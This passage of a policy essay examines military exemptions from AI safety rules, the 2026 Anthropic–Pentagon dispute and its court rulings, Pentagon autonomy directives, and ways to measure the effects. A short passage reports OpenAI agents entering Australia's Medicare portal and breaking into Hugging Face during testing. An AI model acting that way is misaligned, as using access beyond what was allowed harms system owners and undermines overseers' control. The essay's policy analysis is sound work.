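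Under the guidelines, a model that the company fine-tunes itself still counts as the same model. The company's duties might then extend to the military version, though a court could decide that the exclusion covers a product made only for an army.

A ministry that trains its own model only for military use has no duties under the Act, and a contractor that trains one for a single ministry probably has none either. The exemption matters most in these cases, because a model can cause an accident during training or testing, long before anyone uses it in a war.

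A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, even if training is still under way. If a government then classifies the civilian project, the company can say that it no longer plans to sell the model, and the Commission can no longer monitor it. The company's older models remain under the Act while they are on sale. Outside scientists lose access too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how a university laboratory that comes under military classification rules may have to limit its publications and foreign collaborations, so fewer people can check its safety claims.

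An exemption therefore does little harm if armed forces buy the same models as everyone else, but much more if they have their own. As an invented example, suppose a country's developers carry out 20 large training runs a year, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident, and safety rules halve that chance. The country can expect 0.2 serious accidents a year without the rules and 0.1 if they cover every run. If two runs are exempt, it can expect 0.11, which preserves 90% of the benefit. If ten are exempt, it can expect 0.15, which preserves only half. The loss would be larger if military runs were more dangerous than civilian ones.

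### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, no federal law gives frontier developers duties like those in the EU AI Act, so the limits on how the armed forces use a commercial model depend largely on the contract. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, clashed over such limits in 2026. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts.

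US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In March 2025 the defence department began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers with weaker safeguards against misuse. The commercial version's safeguards can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity, while those in Claude Gov only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

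By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations, so the NSA's reported hacking with Mythos would not obviously have broken them. The terms still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The court later pointed out that the second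 threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with the first.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

The department and Anthropic disagreed mainly about who should decide which uses to allow. The department may not have wanted either of the uses Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

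The department had a reasonable argument. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that armed forces face operational uncertainty if an important supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. A company with that much control could also influence a war without answering to voters.

A use can be lawful and still unsafe. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. An independent regulator could have tested this claim. Without one, only Anthropic, as the seller, and the department, as the customer, could judge it, and both had a stake in the result.

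### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington because the department had used two laws against it. The California court ruled provisionally for the company on 26 March, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

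On 27 August the California court gave its full judgment. It found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. It also found no evidence that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the model was running on a national-security system. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September, the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, which also covers suppliers who "manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that its good intentions made no difference. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now designate any contractor whose terms it disliked.

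On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

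The September ruling matters for civilian safety because a regulator might require a company to train its model to refuse dangerous requests, and the company could now lose its military customers over that training. It could sell the armed forces a separate version, or save money by weakening the refusals in every version. The ruling doesn't require anyone to weaken a civilian model, and Anthropic accepted exclusion rather than give up its two limits, but a company that depended more on military contracts might choose differently.

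A national-security memorandum that Trump issued on 5 June could delay the benefits that Trager and colleagues expect civilian rules to bring to the armed forces. Agencies must use contract terms that prevent any company from disabling, degrading or materially modifying an AI system they rely on, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, explains that suppliers need the government's approval before making such changes. If a regulator ordered a developer to fix a dangerous flaw, hospitals could get the fix the same day, while soldiers might keep using the faulty version until an official approved the change.

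Constantin also argues that the dispute could not have taken the same form in Europe, where a company that refused a military use would rely on its contract rather than regulation. That is true of the military use itself, but the company would still have regulatory duties for any model it also sold to civilians.

### Commercial models in military operations

The armed forces clearly used commercial models in operations during 2026, but reliable public sources don't show which model was used for which task, or whether one contributed to a mistaken strike. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), published in The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the appeals court's April order, which states that the department began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024. The US military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools"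 in the conflict with Iran and says that humans made the final decisions, but Fox News' report of this doesn't name a model.

One company's refusal did not limit the armed forces for long. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Constantin reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. The break may have been incomplete, since the California court noted in August that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. A law that bound every supplier would be much harder to avoid than one company's contract.

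### Whether national-security arguments lower safety standards

An exemption could also do harm outside the armed forces if national security arguments weakened safety standards that engineers have applied for decades. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a US research group, believe this is happening. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they compare AI with nuclear power. Even during an arms race with the Soviet Union, engineers worked out how much risk from nuclear power the public would accept. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, with a much lower target for designers.

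Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should calculate the risks and society should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody has set limits on acceptable risk for AI, so companies and AI safety organisations have taken over that decision. These companies and organisations have also given terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" looser meanings. In older industries, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. A general-purpose model isn't built for one particular use, so a company can test it extensively without showing that it is safe for, say, choosing targets.

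Khlaaf and Myers West are right that no agreed limit exists. It is harder to show that standards for military AI have fallen, because that would require failure rates from systems in service, which armed forces rarely publish. Where others want one binding regime, Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI to meet the safety-engineering standards that defence departments already have, such as the Pentagon's MIL-STD-882, which requires engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and reduce the rest. An army could do this without a civilian regulator. They also regard claims about existential risk, which motivate the proposed ban on superintelligence, as speculative and part of the problem.

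They add that military and civilian engineers borrow standards from each other. Even with a military exemption, if an army accepted a weak test for a model that directs drones, a company might later cite that test when selling a similar model to a hospital or a power grid operator.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri criticises a related idea, that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The ban never became law. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, identifies three assumptions behind such proposals and rejects all of them:

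1. **A faster country gains a lasting lead.** Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
2. **Safety rules slow innovation down.** Abiri argues that clear rules can speed it up by reducing uncertainty, and cites car makers that developed new technology under environmental standards.
3. **The extra speed makes the country safer.** Abiri expects the opposite, because deregulation would also help hostile states with cyberattacks and disinformation, make biological weapons easier to obtain, and eventually leave developers with systems they cannot control.

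The first reply has held up fairly well, since Chinese models remain close behind American ones, although they have not caught up. The comparison with cars is weaker, because car makers usually have years to prepare for a new standard, while AI companies release new models every few months. The third reply is strongest for misuse, because a model that criminals can easily abuse endangers the country that built it.

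Abiri's argument, though, is mainly about weakening civilian rules. A government could avoid most of these objections by keeping strict rules for companies and exempting only its armed forces, which is what supporters of a separate civilian regime want. The argument counts against their position only if the exemption grows, for example if companies persuade governments to treat their most capable civilian models as national-security projects.

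### Rules the armed forces already have

The best-known accidents of 2026 happened outside military programmes. OpenAI's agents entered Australia's Medicare portal and broke into Hugging Face during the company's own development and testing, where a civilian regulator could set rules. The EU AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model's release, so lawmakers who want to prevent such accidents may need to narrow the research exclusion before the military one. However, armed forces have more reason than companies to hide an accident, so the lack of known military cases is weak evidence that none occurred.

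Military AI also has its own rules. The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and updated in 2023. It does not ban such weapons. Their designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. Engineers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review some of them before development and again before troops use them. DOD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, also describes this testing and review.

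The deputy defence secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report and explain any waiver to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. A US Senate committee approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons in mid-2026, but its vote does not bind the Pentagon.

The Pentagon also has rules for software that is not part of a weapon. Since 8 September 2026, its developers have had to treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports. Many private companies have no such legal duty. The department must also record which models it uses, which would help investigators after an accident.

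These rules have gaps where frontier models are most useful. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, so it does not cover an agent that breaks into foreign networks. It also covers only weapons, and a general model that recommends targets to an officer may not count as one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the US think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain of steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) notes that people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. The update and reviews could fill these gaps or loosen the existing rules.

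The directive binds the Pentagon, so Simmons-Edler and colleagues go too far when they write that no binding standards govern how armed forces design, test and deploy AI. But they are right that most rules offer principles without measurements. Their example is a targeting model trained to recognise vehicles in forests that misidentifies them in deserts. A commander could exercise human judgment over every strike and still approve attacks on the wrong targets, because nobody had measured how often the model fails there.

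The Pentagon also enforces its own directive. The officials who review a weapon work for the same secretary as those who want it quickly, and Congress may hear of a problem only after a waiver. By contrast, a company's regulator does not share in its profits. Military rules could offer similar protection if an inspector general or another official outside the chain of command had the staff and authority to test models and stop their use.

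### Evidence that would decide the matter

The most useful figure would be the share of frontier training done only for armed forces. That share seems small at present, because defence ministries mostly adapt commercial models. The June memorandum calls for a plan for high-security AI computing facilities, according to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*. Civilian duties will still cover most of the danger if the Pentagon uses these facilities to run models that companies have already trained and tested, but the exemption will matter much more if it trains its own frontier models there.

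Evaluators with security clearances could also run the same safety tests on a commercial model and its military version. For instance, they could ask each one to complete a task on a simulated network and count how often it enters a system without permission. They could publish only the difference between the two rates, which would reveal little about what the military version can do. A small difference would mean that tests of the base model are a good guide to both.

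Accident rates would be harder to compare. If companies had one serious incident in every 1,000 agent tests, an army would need about 3,000 tests without one to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate was lower. Perhaps few armies have run that many, and someone independent would have to confirm that they had reported every incident.

Researchers can already look for effects on civilian products without access to secrets. They could test whether a company's public models refused fewer dangerous requests after the company accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, and compare the change with that in models from companies that had not signed. If refusals fell only at the companies that signed, military contracts would probably be lowering civilian safety as well.
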